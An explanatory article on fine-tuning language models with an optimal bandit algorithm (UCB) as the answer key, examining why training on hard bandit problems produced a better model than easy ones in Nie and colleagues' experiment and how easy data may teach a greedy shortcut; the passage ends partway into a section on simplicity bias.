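# Hard and easy training examples when fine-tuning language models to make optimal decisions

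## Fine-tuning a language model on optimal decisions

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. These examples usually come from people, who write good answers or rate the model's own. For some decision problems, the examples can instead come from an algorithm mathematically proven to decide well. Developers can run the algorithm on as many problems as they like, record its choices, and train the model to predict them. *EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) calls this optimal-behaviour fine-tuning or oracle behaviour fine-tuning (OFT), where the oracle is the algorithm whose choices serve as the correct answers. The paper's oracle solves bandit problems, which are among the simplest decisions in which an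 agent has to learn while it acts.

### The bandit problem

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among the same options without knowing how good each one is. The options are called arms, after the slot machines once nicknamed "one-armed bandits". In one version from Nie and colleagues, a language model recommends items for a fashion shop. Each round, it recommends one of five items and receives a reward of 1 or 0. Each item has a fixed probability of earning a 1, which the model can only estimate from results, and the model isn't told what the other four items would have earned. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* that this makes exploration necessary, because an agent that never tries the best arm cannot find out that it is the best.

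How hard the problem is depends largely on the gap, the difference in average reward between the best arm and the second best. In both papers' 0-or-1 problems, the best arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 plus half the gap, and every other arm does so with probability 0.5 minus half the gap. A gap of 0.5 makes an easy problem, with the best arm at 75% and the rest at 25%. A gap of 0.2 makes a hard one, with 60% against 40%. By a rough calculation, an agent needs about 6 tries of each arm for a gap of 0.5 to equal two standard errors, and about 48 tries of each for a gap of 0.2. Extra arms also make the problem harder, since there are more alternatives to rule out.

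The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost over all rounds by not always choosing the best arm:

regret = sum over rounds of (average reward of the best arm − average reward of the arm chosen)

An agent that picks at random among five arms for 1,000 rounds is wrong about 800 times. With a gap of 0.2, each error loses 0.2 in reward on average, so the agent's regret comes to about 160 and keeps growing at the same pace. A good algorithm errs less and less often, so its regret per round falls towards zero. For problems of this type, the regret of the best algorithms grows roughly in proportion to the number of arms times the logarithm of the number of rounds, divided by the gap. Each mistake on a hard problem, where the gap is small, loses less reward, but over a long run an agent makes so many more mistakes that its total loss is larger.

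The obvious strategy is greedy, which means always picking the arm with the best average so far and making no allowance for uncertainty. This strategy can abandon the best arm too early. Suppose the agent tries each arm once, the best arm happens to return 0, and some other arm returns 1. The best arm's average is now 0, and the other arm's average can never fall to 0, so the greedy agent never tries the best arm again. With five arms and a gap of 0.2, this opening alone makes the agent abandon the best arm in about 35% of runs (a 40% chance that the best arm returns 0, times an 87% chance that at least one of the other four returns 1). With a gap of 0.5, the figure is about 17%. Other unlucky sequences add to the failure rate. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the greedy algorithm 1,000 times on the hard problem, for 100 rounds each, it never chose the best arm during the second half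 of the run in 48% of cases. For UCB, the algorithm that Nie and colleagues use as their oracle, the figure was 2%.

### The UCB rule

UCB stands for Upper Confidence Bound. It gives each arm a score and picks the arm with the highest:

score = observed average + a × √(log(t) / N)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the agent has tried this arm, log is the natural logarithm, and a is a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets. The second term is a bonus for having been tried little. It shrinks as N grows and creeps upwards while an arm sits idle. (An arm with no tries has no defined score, so the agent starts by trying each one once.)

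Suppose a = 1 and t = 12. Arm A has an average of 0.6 over 10 tries, and arm B has an average of 0.5 over 2 tries.

| | Average | Tries | Bonus | UCB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 0.6 | 10 | √(2.48 / 10) ≈ 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Arm B | 0.5 | 2 | √(2.48 / 2) ≈ 1.11 | 1.61 |

UCB picks B, whereas a greedy chooser picks A. A looks better so far, but B has only one success and one failure, so it could be far better or far worse than A. If B is bad, UCB loses little by trying it, because it soon switches back to A. If B returns 0, its score drops to 1.26, still above A's 1.11, so UCB tries B once more. If that also returns 0, B's score falls to 1.06 and UCB goes back to A. It will eventually try B again, because log(t) keeps growing even when B isn't tried, so a run of bad luck never eliminates an arm permanently.

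The constant a affects which option UCB chooses. At a = 0 the rule is the greedy choice, and in this example any value below about 0.16 also selects A. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which also trained language models on UCB's choices, set it to 0.5. Even at that value, UCB chose the arm with the best average so far in 83% of the first 50 rounds of the paper's five-armed test problems, and in 95% of rounds over a full run of 300. The bonuses shrink as the tries accumulate, so the averages come to decide nearly every choice. In a record of a long run, UCB therefore mostly makes the choices a greedy agent would have made, and explores in only a small minority of rounds.

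UCB is called optimal because its regret grows about as slowly as that of any algorithm over long runs. Its individual choices need not be the best available, since it isn't told in advance which arm is best. Chen and colleagues found that models trained to imitate UCB matched or beat it on regret over 300 rounds, partly by being greedier. UCB therefore supplies good answers to learn from, though another algorithm may do slightly better on a run of limited length.

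### Training on the oracle's choices

The language models of 2023 did not reliably explore by themselves. Krishnamurthy and colleagues posed bandit problems in plain text to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and varied the wording of the prompt. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when the prompt combined a hint to explore, a ready-made summary of each arm's tries and average reward, and an instruction to reason step by step. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 effectively gave up on the best arm in more than 60% of 20 runs of 500 rounds each. They concluded that more complex settings might call for fine-tuning or specially chosen training data.

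To build such data, Nie and colleagues ran UCB on bandit problems and kept each trajectory, the full sequence of choices and rewards in one run. A run of 300 rounds gives 300 training examples, each pairing the history so far with the arm UCB picked next. The model must be given the history as text. The simplest format, raw history, lists every past choice with its reward. A richer format, algorithm-guided support, gives the average and the bonus that UCB would compute for each arm, so the model only has to add the two and compare the totals.

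The model reads the history and assigns a probability to each possible next action. Training then penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the oracle's action:

loss = −log P(oracle's action | history), averaged over all training examples

In the worked example, the oracle's action is B. A model with a greedy tendency might put 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, which gives a loss of 2.30. Each training step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss. Once the model puts 0.9 on B, the loss is 0.11. Nie and colleagues compute the loss only over the words that name the action, so the model is not trained to reproduce the history.

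The formula does not include rewards, so if UCB tries B and gets no reward, B is still the correct answer. At equal probabilities, the formula also penalizes an error that hardly matters as much as one that abandons the best arm for the rest of the run. The method needs a consistent answer key, which UCB provides because the same history always leads to the same choice, apart from exact ties. Chen and colleagues chose UCB as their oracle partly for that reason. In their supervised version, the training answers also work through the arithmetic for each arm before naming the choice, so the model learns to write out the calculation and not just guess its result.

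### How this differs from demonstrations and from copying

The same trajectories can also be used without training. In few-shot demonstration, the developer puts worked examples into the prompt before the history of the current problem and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Nie and colleagues used five UCB trajectories. Anything the model learns from them lasts only while they are in the prompt. Space is also a constraint, because a raw history gets longer with every round and models tend to use long prompts less well than short ones. Fine-tuning can draw on many thousands of decisions and needs no examples at the time of use. Neither method requires knowing the formula behind the choices, so both would work with an oracle whose inner workings are secret.

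Training a model to reproduce an expert's actions is an old idea in machine learning, called behaviour cloning. Nie and colleagues argue that their method is different because behaviour cloning copies a fixed policy, one that responds to a given situation in the same way throughout the data, while their oracle improves with experience. The shop's five items are the same in round 10 and round 200, yet UCB may recommend a different one because of what it has learned in between. The model therefore has to predict the action from the situation together with all the earlier experience, and so it imitates the process of improving.

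This distinction seems to describe the input correctly, but it is narrower than it sounds, because both methods maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge. If the whole history counts as part of the situation, UCB is itself a fixed rule that maps histories to arms, and the model is cloning that rule. Chen and colleagues simply call the approach imitation.

The method also shares a known weakness of cloning. The training histories come from UCB's own runs, but a model in use faces histories produced by its own choices, including mistakes, and it has had little training on histories like these. A side experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggests how much the source of a history can matter. Given 30-round histories, UCB's next choice was the least-tried arm 46% of the time when the histories came from uniformly random play, and 9% of the time when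 they came from UCB's own play.

### Overfitting, shortcuts and the choice of problems

A model can match UCB's choice on every training example without having learned UCB's rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three possibilities by where the model fails. An overfitted model is right on the training examples but wrong on new examples drawn in the same way, which researchers call "in-distribution". A shortcut is a rule that also works on in-distribution examples but fails on "out-of-distribution" examples, which differ systematically from the training examples. The intended solution works on all three sets of examples.

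Their toy case is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes move to other corners, because it learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It had no way to determine from the training pictures whether it was meant to use shape or position, and no test on similar pictures would have exposed the problem.

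A model trained on UCB's choices in five-armed problems with a gap of 0.5 has overfit if it does badly on a new five-armed problem with the same gap. It has learned a shortcut if it does well there but fails when the gap narrows or the number of arms rises. Chen and colleagues report a failure of the second kind, though in their case the rewards changed. Their model, fine-tuned on problems with rewards of 0 and 1, followed UCB closely on other problems of that family. On problems where rewards could be negative, it frequently miscalculated the UCB scores and then disregarded its own calculations. They call this overfitting to the training distribution, which is common usage but looser than Geirhos and colleagues' definition. Under the stricter definition it is a shortcut failure, although the cause looks more like a loss of arithmetic skill than a clever trick.

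Bandit problems are convenient for this kind of study because the intended solution, UCB, can be written in one line. Geirhos and colleagues remark that writing down the intended solution is mostly impossible for complex tasks, which is why people resort to learning from examples. With bandit problems, a researcher can compute what UCB would do after any history and compare the model's choice with it, on problems as similar to the training set or as different from it as she likes.

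UCB can supply answers for any bandit problem with very little computation, so the developer can generate plenty of training examples and mainly has to decide which problems to draw them from. She can make the gap between the arms wide or narrow and use five arms or twenty. In easy problems the better arm soon stands out, while in hard ones the averages stay close together for longer, which gives the bonus more chances to decide the choice. Nie and colleagues tried a set of each kind, and the harder set produced the better fine-tuned model, even though the easier set worked better as demonstrations in the prompt.

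## The bandit experiment that compared hard and easy training examples

Nie and colleagues collected UCB's choices on their easiest and hardest types of bandit problem, and fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, on each set separately. They tested both models on the same 16 types of problem and scored each by the share of statistical comparisons it won against its rivals. The model trained on hard problems scored 65.6%, and the one trained on easy problems scored 54.5%. When they instead put UCB's runs into the prompt as demonstrations, Flash did better with runs on easy problems (50.2%) than with runs on hard ones (43.0%). The paper first appeared in October 2024, and Nie and colleagues published a revised version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

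### The two training sets

Both sets use rewards of 0 and 1, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | 5 | 20 |
| Gap | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a reward: best arm / every other arm | 75% / 25% | 60% / 40% |
| Items | Videos with meaningless names ("AA") | Clothes with descriptive names ("Supreme Sylvan Sandals") |
| Rounds per run | 300 | 1,000 |
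| Training decisions in 50 runs | 15,000 | 50,000 |

The last row assumes 50 runs for each set, which seems to be what the paper means. By the same rough calculation as before, an agent needs about 6 tries of each arm for the wide gap and 48 for the narrow one. If it spread its tries evenly, it could pick out the best arm after about 30 of the 300 rounds in an easy run, but would need about 960 of the 1,000 in a hard run.

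Each training prompt casts the model as a recommender for an online boutique or a video platform. It lists the items, advises the model to balance exploration against using what it has learned, gives the history so far, and asks for the next item. In the printed examples with raw history, the prompt also tells the model to answer with only a name and no explanation. The model therefore can't write out averages and bonuses, as the models of Chen and colleagues did, and has to choose a name directly from a list of up to 1,000 past rewards.

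Nie and colleagues wrote out each set in two formats, raw history and algorithm-guided support, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Flash on each version, making four models in total. They tested each model with histories in the format used to train it.

### The test problems and the win rate

The 16 test configurations cover every combination of four two-way choices: 5 or 20 arms, videos or clothes, an easier or a harder setting, and one of two kinds of reward. Half of the configurations use rewards of 0 and 1, with a gap of 0.5 in the easier setting and 0.2 in the harder one. The other half use Gaussian rewards, which are random numbers from a bell curve and can be negative or well above 1. Each arm's average also comes from a bell curve, centred on zero, so the gap varies from one problem to the next. Both curves have a spread of 1 in the easier setting and 3 in the harder one. Chen and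 colleagues point out that the larger spread doesn't necessarily make a Gaussian problem harder, because the arms' averages move apart as the noise grows. The real contrast between wide and narrow gaps is therefore in the configurations with rewards of 0 and 1.

The 16 test configurations included both training types, but with different items and with the rewards assigned to them differently. Eight configurations had five arms, like the easy set, and eight had 20, like the hard set. The item names were split the same way, so neither training set matched more configurations than the other. Neither set contained Gaussian rewards, so half of the test used a kind of reward that none of the models had been fine-tuned on.

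Averaging rewards across such different problems would mean little, so Nie and colleagues computed a win rate:

1. Run each agent 30 times on a configuration and add up its reward in each run.
2. Take two agents and compare their 30 totals with a t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.
3. If the answer is less than 5% of the time, the agent with the higher average scores a win. Otherwise neither does.
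4. Repeat this for every rival and every configuration. The win rate is the share of its comparisons that the agent won.

For example, if an agent beats one rival in 12 of the 16 configurations and another in 4, it wins 16 of 32 comparisons, a win rate of 50%.

The appendix gives win rates for 33 agents: UCB and 32 combinations of a language model with some form of prompt or training. The percentages are consistent with 512 comparisons per agent (32 rivals in 16 configurations). UCB won 90.6% of its comparisons, an average of 29 out of 32 per configuration.

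An agent's win rate depends on which rivals it is compared with, and it doesn't measure how much reward the agent earned. Of the 33 agents, 14 run on Gemma 2B or Gemma 9B, two small Google models, and none of those scored above 10.5%. An agent that beat only those 14, in every configuration, would have a win rate of 44%. The difference between 54.5% and 65.6% therefore probably comes mostly from comparisons with the stronger agents.

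### Results of the fine-tuning

These are the appendix figures for Flash, before and after fine-tuning:

| Training | Raw history | Algorithm-guided support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 32.2% |
| Easy set | 54.5% | 10.4% |
| Hard set | 65.6% | 28.3% |

With raw history, training on easy examples roughly doubled the model's score, and training on hard examples raised it another 11 points. Those points amount to 57 more wins out of 512, or between three and four more rivals beaten per configuration on average. Training on hard examples also raised Flash's score above that of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose best was 60.0%. Nie and colleagues focus on that comparison in their short summary for ICML, where they also warn that there are many caveats about how to pick the training data.

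With algorithm-guided support, training on either set lowered the model's score. The easy set reduced it from 32.2% to 10.4%, about the same as an untrained Gemma 2B, while the hard set reduced it to 28.3%.

Training on hard problems gave better results than training on easy ones in both formats, which is some evidence that the main result isn't an accident of one training run. But the format mattered much more than the difficulty. Switching from support to raw history added 44 points when training on the easy set and 37 on the hard set, while switching from easy to hard problems added 11 points with raw history and 18 with support.

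This makes one discrepancy in the paper important. In the main text, Nie and colleagues say the easy set used algorithm-guided support and the hard set used raw history. If that were true of the 54.5% and 65.6% scores, the comparison would mix up difficulty with format, and the format effect is large enough to make the comparison worthless. But the appendix lists both scores under raw history and gives the 10.4% separately as the score for easy training with support. Another table in the revised paper also labels the easy-trained model as a raw-history model, so the description in the main text is probably a mistake.

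The poor results with support are surprising, since it leaves the model only an addition and a comparison to do. Nie and colleagues suggest that complete sequences of choices and rewards contain richer information, from which a model can learn subtler patterns. That could explain why the model learned more from raw history, but not why training with support made it worse than it was before training.

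Nie and colleagues also fine-tuned Flash on contextual bandits, in which the best choice depends on a description of the situation. In their version, the model chooses a film to recommend to a particular user. They trained on 200 runs of 200 rounds each and tested on users who weren't in the training data. Flash scored 89.3% after fine-tuning with support, against 28.6% after fine-tuning with raw history and 46.4% with support but no fine-tuning, so the support format isn't bad for fine-tuning in general. LinUCB, the version of UCB for such problems, scored 96.4%. There were only two configurations of this kind, so these figures seem to rest on 28 comparisons per agent, and a single comparison moves the score by 3.6 points. They varied only the format here, so this experiment doesn't test easy against hard data again.

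### The reversal with demonstrations

Nie and colleagues tried their five-run demonstrations with all four language models and in two formats: the raw history and a summary of each arm's number of tries and average reward.

| Model | Format | No demonstrations | Easy demonstrations | Hard demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Summary | 34.8% | 50.2% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Raw history | 27.7% | 27.5% | 15.2% |
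| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Summary | 60.0% | 56.4% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Raw history | 45.5% | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 9B | Summary | 5.3% | 9.2% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 9B | Raw history | 10.5% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2B | Summary | 10.5% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 2B | Raw history | 7.6% | 4.7% | 2.9% |

(The labels are inconsistent here too. In the main text, Nie and colleagues give the 50.2% and the 56.4% as scores for algorithm-guided support, so these demonstrations may have included UCB's bonuses as well.)

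Easy demonstrations beat hard ones in six of the eight pairs, and in the other two the difference was a point or less. Most of the time, though, easy demonstrations just lowered the score less than hard ones did. Demonstrations raised the score in only two rows, Flash and Gemma 9B with summaries, and Gemma 9B rose only from 5.3% to about 9%. The claim that easy demonstrations help therefore depends mostly on one model, Flash, with one format.

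Nie and colleagues suggest that a handful of examples may be too few for a model to use when the problem is complex and the reward signals are subtle. This is plausible because the best arm in a hard run fails 40% of the time, and it would take more than five runs to infer from UCB's behavior alone why it keeps returning to that arm.

Length is another possible cause. Five complete runs contain 1,500 rounds in the easy setting and 5,000 in the hard one, and Nie and colleagues note that models use long prompts less well. The results for Flash fit this explanation, since easy demonstrations led by 12 points with raw history, where the difference in length is largest, and by 7 points with summaries. For Pro, easy demonstrations had no advantage with raw history. This might mean that the larger model handles long prompts better, or it might be noise.

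Pro did worse with demonstrations in every case. Nie and colleagues hypothesize that hand-made examples disrupt the step-by-step reasoning of larger models. But the raw-history prompts with demonstrations printed in the paper include an instruction not to explain the answer, so it is unclear how much step-by-step reasoning Pro was doing.

Trying out examples in a prompt is therefore a poor way to choose training data. On Flash, it would have led a developer to choose the easy set, which produced the weaker fine-tuned model.

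### From five arms to 20

The best evidence for easy data comes from the same paper. In the revised version, Nie and colleagues tested whether training on easy five-armed problems helps on harder 20-armed ones. The model trained on easy problems won 48.4% of its comparisons on the 20-armed problems, compared with 34.0% for untrained Flash and 43.0% for Flash with easy demonstrations.

The gain from training is larger than a comparison with the 34.0% would show, because untrained Flash got that score with a summary of the history, while the fine-tuned model used raw history. With raw history, untrained Flash scored only 21.9% on problems with 20 arms. Training on easy examples therefore raised the score by 26.5 points with both models using raw history.

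Nie and colleagues label these problems as hard, but their figures probably cover all eight configurations with 20 arms, including those with a wide gap. The four hard configurations would provide only 128 comparisons, and no number of wins out of 128 rounds to the reported 34.0%, while 87 wins out of 256 does. If the figures do cover all eight, the easy-trained model's overall score of 54.5% implies about 60.5% on problems with five arms.

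| Flash with raw history | 5 arms | 20 arms | All 16 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.6% | 21.9% | 27.7% |
| Easy-trained | about 60.5% (inferred) | 48.4% | 54.5% |
| Hard-trained | not published | not published | 65.6% |

On this reading, easy training raised the win rate by roughly 27 points with both five and 20 arms. A model that had learned something useful only for five-armed problems should have gained much less with 20. The evidence is indirect, because equal gains in win rate needn't mean equal gains in reward, but it looks more like partial learning of a general strategy than a failure to generalise.

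The missing entries for the hard-trained model would help show where its advantage comes from. If it did no better than the easy-trained model on five-armed problems, it must have won about 71% of its comparisons with 20 arms to reach 65.6% overall. If the two models were equal with 20 arms, the hard-trained one must have won about 83% with five. That seems unlikely, since Gemini 1.5 Pro won only 67.6% there with algorithm-guided support. So at least part of the hard set's advantage almost certainly comes from problems with 20 arms, and possibly all of it does. If all of it does, the experiment mainly shows that training on 20-armed problems improves performance on other problems of that size, which is a much weaker claim than that hard problems teach a better rule.

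### What else differed between the sets

Nie and colleagues compared the two extremes of their collection, which differed in the gap, the number of arms, the item names, the length of the runs and the number of training decisions. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

The simplest alternative explanation is that the hard-trained model learned from more decisions. If each set has 50 runs, it saw more than three times as many decisions as the easy-trained model, and more data usually helps. UCB could have generated 167 easy runs with very little compute, which would have given both sets the same number of decisions.

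Run length also favours the hard set, which contains histories of every length up to 1,000 rounds, while the easy set has none longer than 300. Nie and colleagues give test lengths only for problems with 10 and 30 arms, which must be another slip, since their simple bandits have 5 and 20. But their appendix covers rounds up to 1,000 on the 0-or-1 problems, so some test runs were much longer than any in the easy set. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on runs of 50 rounds, one of them showed a jump in calculation errors at round 51, just past the training length.

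History length can't fully explain the hard set's advantage, though. With algorithm-guided support, the prompt has one entry per arm no matter how long the run has lasted, and the hard set still led by 18 points. The hard and easy sets still differed in other ways in that comparison, including the number of arms and the amount of data.

The effect of the names is harder to guess. A model might choose an item because of its descriptive name, so training on clothes could teach it to ignore names and use the rewards instead. Clothes also have longer names, and the loss covers every word of the chosen name, so each decision in the hard set involves more words to predict. Most of the extra words probably add little to the training, because the first word or two usually determine the rest.

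The size of the effect is also somewhat uncertain. Nie and colleagues list one fine-tuned model for each combination of set and format, and they give no margin of error for the win rates. The 512 comparisons aren't independent, because the same 30 runs are compared with all 32 rivals in a configuration, so one lucky batch of runs can produce many wins at once. A lead of 57 wins is probably too large to come from this kind of luck alone, but these data don't show how much the score would vary if the fine-tuning were repeated.

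Nie and colleagues' own explanation is overfitting. They suggest that fine-tuning, with its extensive data, may fit the particular details of the training problems and then generalise poorly to problems with a different structure. In the stricter terms of Geirhos and colleagues, this would be a shortcut. It is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it, and it is incomplete as it stands. The hard set has particular details too, and the explanation doesn't say why a model would fit the easy ones more narrowly. (There are possible reasons, which have to do with how often the bonus decides UCB's choice.)

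If the easy-trained model overfitted, it should do at least as well as the hard-trained model on new problems of the type it was trained on, with five videos and a gap of 0.5, and fall behind as the problems become less similar. The published win rates can't be used to test this because, apart from the 20-arm figure, they combine all 16 configurations. Nie and colleagues also fitted curves to the agents' regret, separately for the easiest and the hardest problems with rewards of 0 and 1, but they don't compare the two models when discussing the curves. They promised to release their experiment logs, which should make the comparison possible.

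### Later work on the same kind of training

All four language models in the experiment date from 2024. The result depends on how a small model handles a thousand-line prompt, so it might not hold for newer models. Later papers on fine-tuning models for bandit problems have mostly addressed other questions. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) studied how reinforcement learning affects a model's decisions. In that kind of training, the model learns from the rewards of its own choices and doesn't need an oracle.

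The closest follow-up, which Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, didn't compare easy data with hard data. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen 2.5, a 2024 Alibaba model, on about 33,000 UCB decisions. In their training set with 0-or-1 rewards, each arm's average was a random number between 0 and 1, so easy and hard problems were mixed together. With five arms, this gives an average gap of about 0.17, slightly narrower than in Nie and colleagues' hard set, although individual problems range from trivial to nearly impossible.

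Their models trained only on five-armed problems but still did well on problems with ten arms, where the untrained model did much worse. This agrees with the evidence that a model can apply what it learns from five arms to problems with more, although doubling the number of arms is a milder test than quadrupling it.

They also object to training on problems in which one arm is better than all the others by a fixed gap, as in both of Nie and colleagues' sets. An agent can solve such problems without weighing uncertainty, by trying the arms one after another until it finds one with an average above 0.5. The objection is strongest when a model learns from rewards, because this simple rule would earn nearly as much reward as a good one. When a model learns from UCB's choices, the loss penalises it for following the simple rule wherever that rule and UCB disagree.

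The weakness affects the two sets to different degrees. The best arm must be tried about 12 times in the easy set, and about 96 times in the hard set, for its expected average to be two standard errors above 0.5.

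## Why easy examples can teach a shortcut

Nie and colleagues suggest that the easy-trained model overfitted, but they don't explain why easy problems would make this more likely. One possible reason is that the training loss depends only on how much probability the model gives to UCB's choice. If a simpler rule nearly always makes the same choice as UCB, a model that has learned the simpler rule can lower its loss only slightly by learning UCB. On easy problems, the greedy rule, or "repeat the winner", is such a rule. It matches UCB's choices for most of an easy run, but not for most of a hard one.

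### Two rules that mostly agree

Call d the share of training decisions on which a shortcut and UCB pick different arms. The average loss then has two parts:

loss = (1 − d) × (average loss where the rules agree) + d × (average loss where they disagree)

Either rule can bring the first part close to zero, so only the second part pushes the model towards UCB. When d is zero, as in the pictures of stars and moons, both rules fit the training data equally well, and the outcome depends on which one the network learns more easily. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut, because it treats all parts of a picture alike.

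When d is small but not zero, the exceptions still matter. A model that gives 99% to the shortcut's pick has a loss of at least 4.6 on every decision where UCB picks another arm. Learning UCB would remove this loss, but the model can also reduce it by memorising the exceptions or by becoming less certain everywhere. If it knows only the shortcut, its best option is to give the shortcut's pick a probability of 1 − d and split the rest equally among the other arms. With K arms, this gives:

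loss = −(1 − d) × log(1 − d) − d × log(d / (K − 1))

Generating more runs of the same kind doesn't change d, but it does make the exceptions harder to memorise. Similarly, Geirhos and colleagues point out that datasets still contain systematic biases however large they are.

The argument is strongest when the loss covers only the name of the chosen arm, as in Nie and colleagues' experiment. In Chen and colleagues' supervised training, the model also had to write out the UCB calculation, so a model that just repeated the winner would get most of the text wrong even when it named the right arm. Yet their trained models were more likely than untrained ones to abandon exploration too early, so this kind of shortcut can't be the only source of greedy behaviour.

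### How often UCB repeats the winner

As an illustration, take a bonus weight of 1 and ignore noise, so that each arm's observed average equals its true average. Each time UCB picks an arm, that arm's bonus shrinks, which keeps the scores of all the arms close together over a run. Setting the scores equal after T rounds gives:

gap = √(log(T) / tries of each other arm) − √(log(T) / tries of the best arm)

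The tries must also add up to T. Solving the two conditions together gives these figures for the two training sets:

| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 300 | 1,000 |
| Tries of the best arm | 246 (82%) | 174 (17%) |
| Tries of each other arm | about 13.5 | about 43.5 |
| Bonus of the best arm | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Bonus of each other arm | 0.65 | 0.40 |

In the hard set, UCB has to try each poor arm about 43 times before its bonus falls to 0.40, so the 19 poor arms take up 826 of the 1,000 rounds. In the easy set, UCB spends only 54 rounds on the four poor arms, 32 of them in the first 100 rounds. In the remaining 200 rounds, it picks the best arm 89% of the time.

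"Repeat the winner" therefore agrees with UCB on about 82% of the easy decisions and 17% of the hard ones. On the easy set, a model that guesses at random among the five arms has a loss of 1.61. Using only this shortcut would lower its loss to 0.72, which is 55% of the possible improvement. On the hard set, with 20 arms, the shortcut would lower the loss from 3.00 to 2.89, or 3% of the possible improvement. A model trained on the hard set would have to learn something else to lower its loss substantially.

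Running every combination of gap and number of arms for 1,000 rounds shows how much each contributes:

| UCB's share of tries on the best arm | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 arms | 92% | 69% |
| 20 arms | 64% | 17% |

Adding arms reduces the best arm's share of the tries about as much as narrowing the gap does. A longer run increases that share. If UCB played the hard problem for 10,000 rounds, the best arm would get about 69% of the tries. So for this argument, a run is easy if it continues long after UCB has found the best arm, whatever the gap.

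Nie and colleagues found that UCB picked the best arm an average of 32.7% of the time after 100 rounds and 65.0% after 1,000 on their problems with rewards of 0 and 1. The noise-free calculation with a bonus weight of 1 gives about 33% and 61%. A weight of 0.5 would give 81% after 1,000 rounds, so a weight of 1 seems reasonable. This is only a partial check because it covers the average, and the figure for the hard set alone could be further off.

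### The hard set has a shortcut of its own

Hard examples could also teach a shortcut, because a different simple rule, picking the least-tried arm, matches 83% of the decisions in the hard set. When rewards have no noise, UCB's scores for the poor arms differ only by how often each has been tried, so whenever UCB doesn't pick the best arm, it picks the least-tried one.

| Average loss of a model that knows | Easy set | Hard set |
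|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 1.61 | 3.00 |
| "Repeat the winner" | 0.72 | 2.89 |
| "Pick the arm tried least" | 1.61 | 0.97 |
| UCB | 0 | 0 |

A model that knows only "pick the arm tried least" achieves 67% of the possible improvement on the hard set, more than a model that knows only "repeat the winner" achieves on the easy set. A model that knew both rules and chose between them at random in the right proportions would have a loss of 0.47 on the easy set and 0.46 on the hard set. It would still need to learn when UCB switches between exploring and repeating the winner, and by this calculation the hard set is no better for teaching that. The timing is difficult to learn from either set because the arms' scores often differ by only a few hundredths.

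The disagreement argument can therefore explain the experiment only if "repeat the winner" is also easier to learn than the other shortcut, or more damaging. There are several reasons why it might be.

One is noise. In a real hard run, some poor arms do well by luck and others badly, and UCB tries the lucky ones more often. A poor arm would get about 66 tries if its average were one standard error too high and about 31 if it were one too low, instead of 43. The least-tried arm is then often one that UCB should ignore. Nie and colleagues' measurements suggest that this effect is large. After 1,000 rounds, UCB had given the least-tried arm an average of about 15% of an equal share of the tries, while the noise-free calculation gives 43%. (The published percentages make sense only as shares of an equal split, because the least-tried of five arms can't get more than 20% of all tries.) Krishnamurthy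 and colleagues found that UCB chose the least-tried arm 9% of the time in its own play, which is also several times lower than a noise-free calculation would give. Real hard data therefore probably contradicts this shortcut much more than the table suggests.

Language models also start with habits that resemble "repeat the winner". Schmied and colleagues gave ten-armed problems to Gemma 2 models that had not been trained on the task, with made-up histories in which one arm appeared again and again. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, mostly chose the arm that appeared most often, whatever its rewards (96% of choices in the most extreme case they describe). The model with 27 billion parameters largely avoided this but was greedy, trying only 45% of the arms when it played 20-armed problems for 50 rounds. Schmied and colleagues compare the small model's habit to "copycat" bias,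 a known problem in which models trained by behaviour cloning learn to repeat the previous action.

Gemini 1.5 Flash seems to have had a similar habit. Given summaries of the history, it gave the least-tried arm only about 1% of an equal share after 1,000 rounds. It picked the best arm 10.7% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from random choice across these problems, so it must often have settled on the wrong arm. Training on easy data would mostly teach such a model to repeat a better arm, while hard data contradicts its habit of repeating one arm.

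The hard-trained model's results also make it unlikely that it just learned to pick the least-tried arm. An agent following that rule tries every arm equally often and earns about as much as random play, but this model beat nearly all the other language models in the comparison. The easy-trained model's respectable score, however, doesn't rule out the greedy shortcut, because a model that keeps picking the arm with the best results so far can do well whenever early results happen to favor the best arm.

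### Simplicity bias

The argument also assumes that a neural network will rely on a simple rule even when a better one is available, and earlier research supports this. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks to assign lists of 50 numbers to two classes. At one position in the list, a single cut-off separated the classes. At each of the other positions, the classes alternated across five bands of values, so a network needed four cut-offs to separate them. The number at any one position was enough to classify every list correctly.

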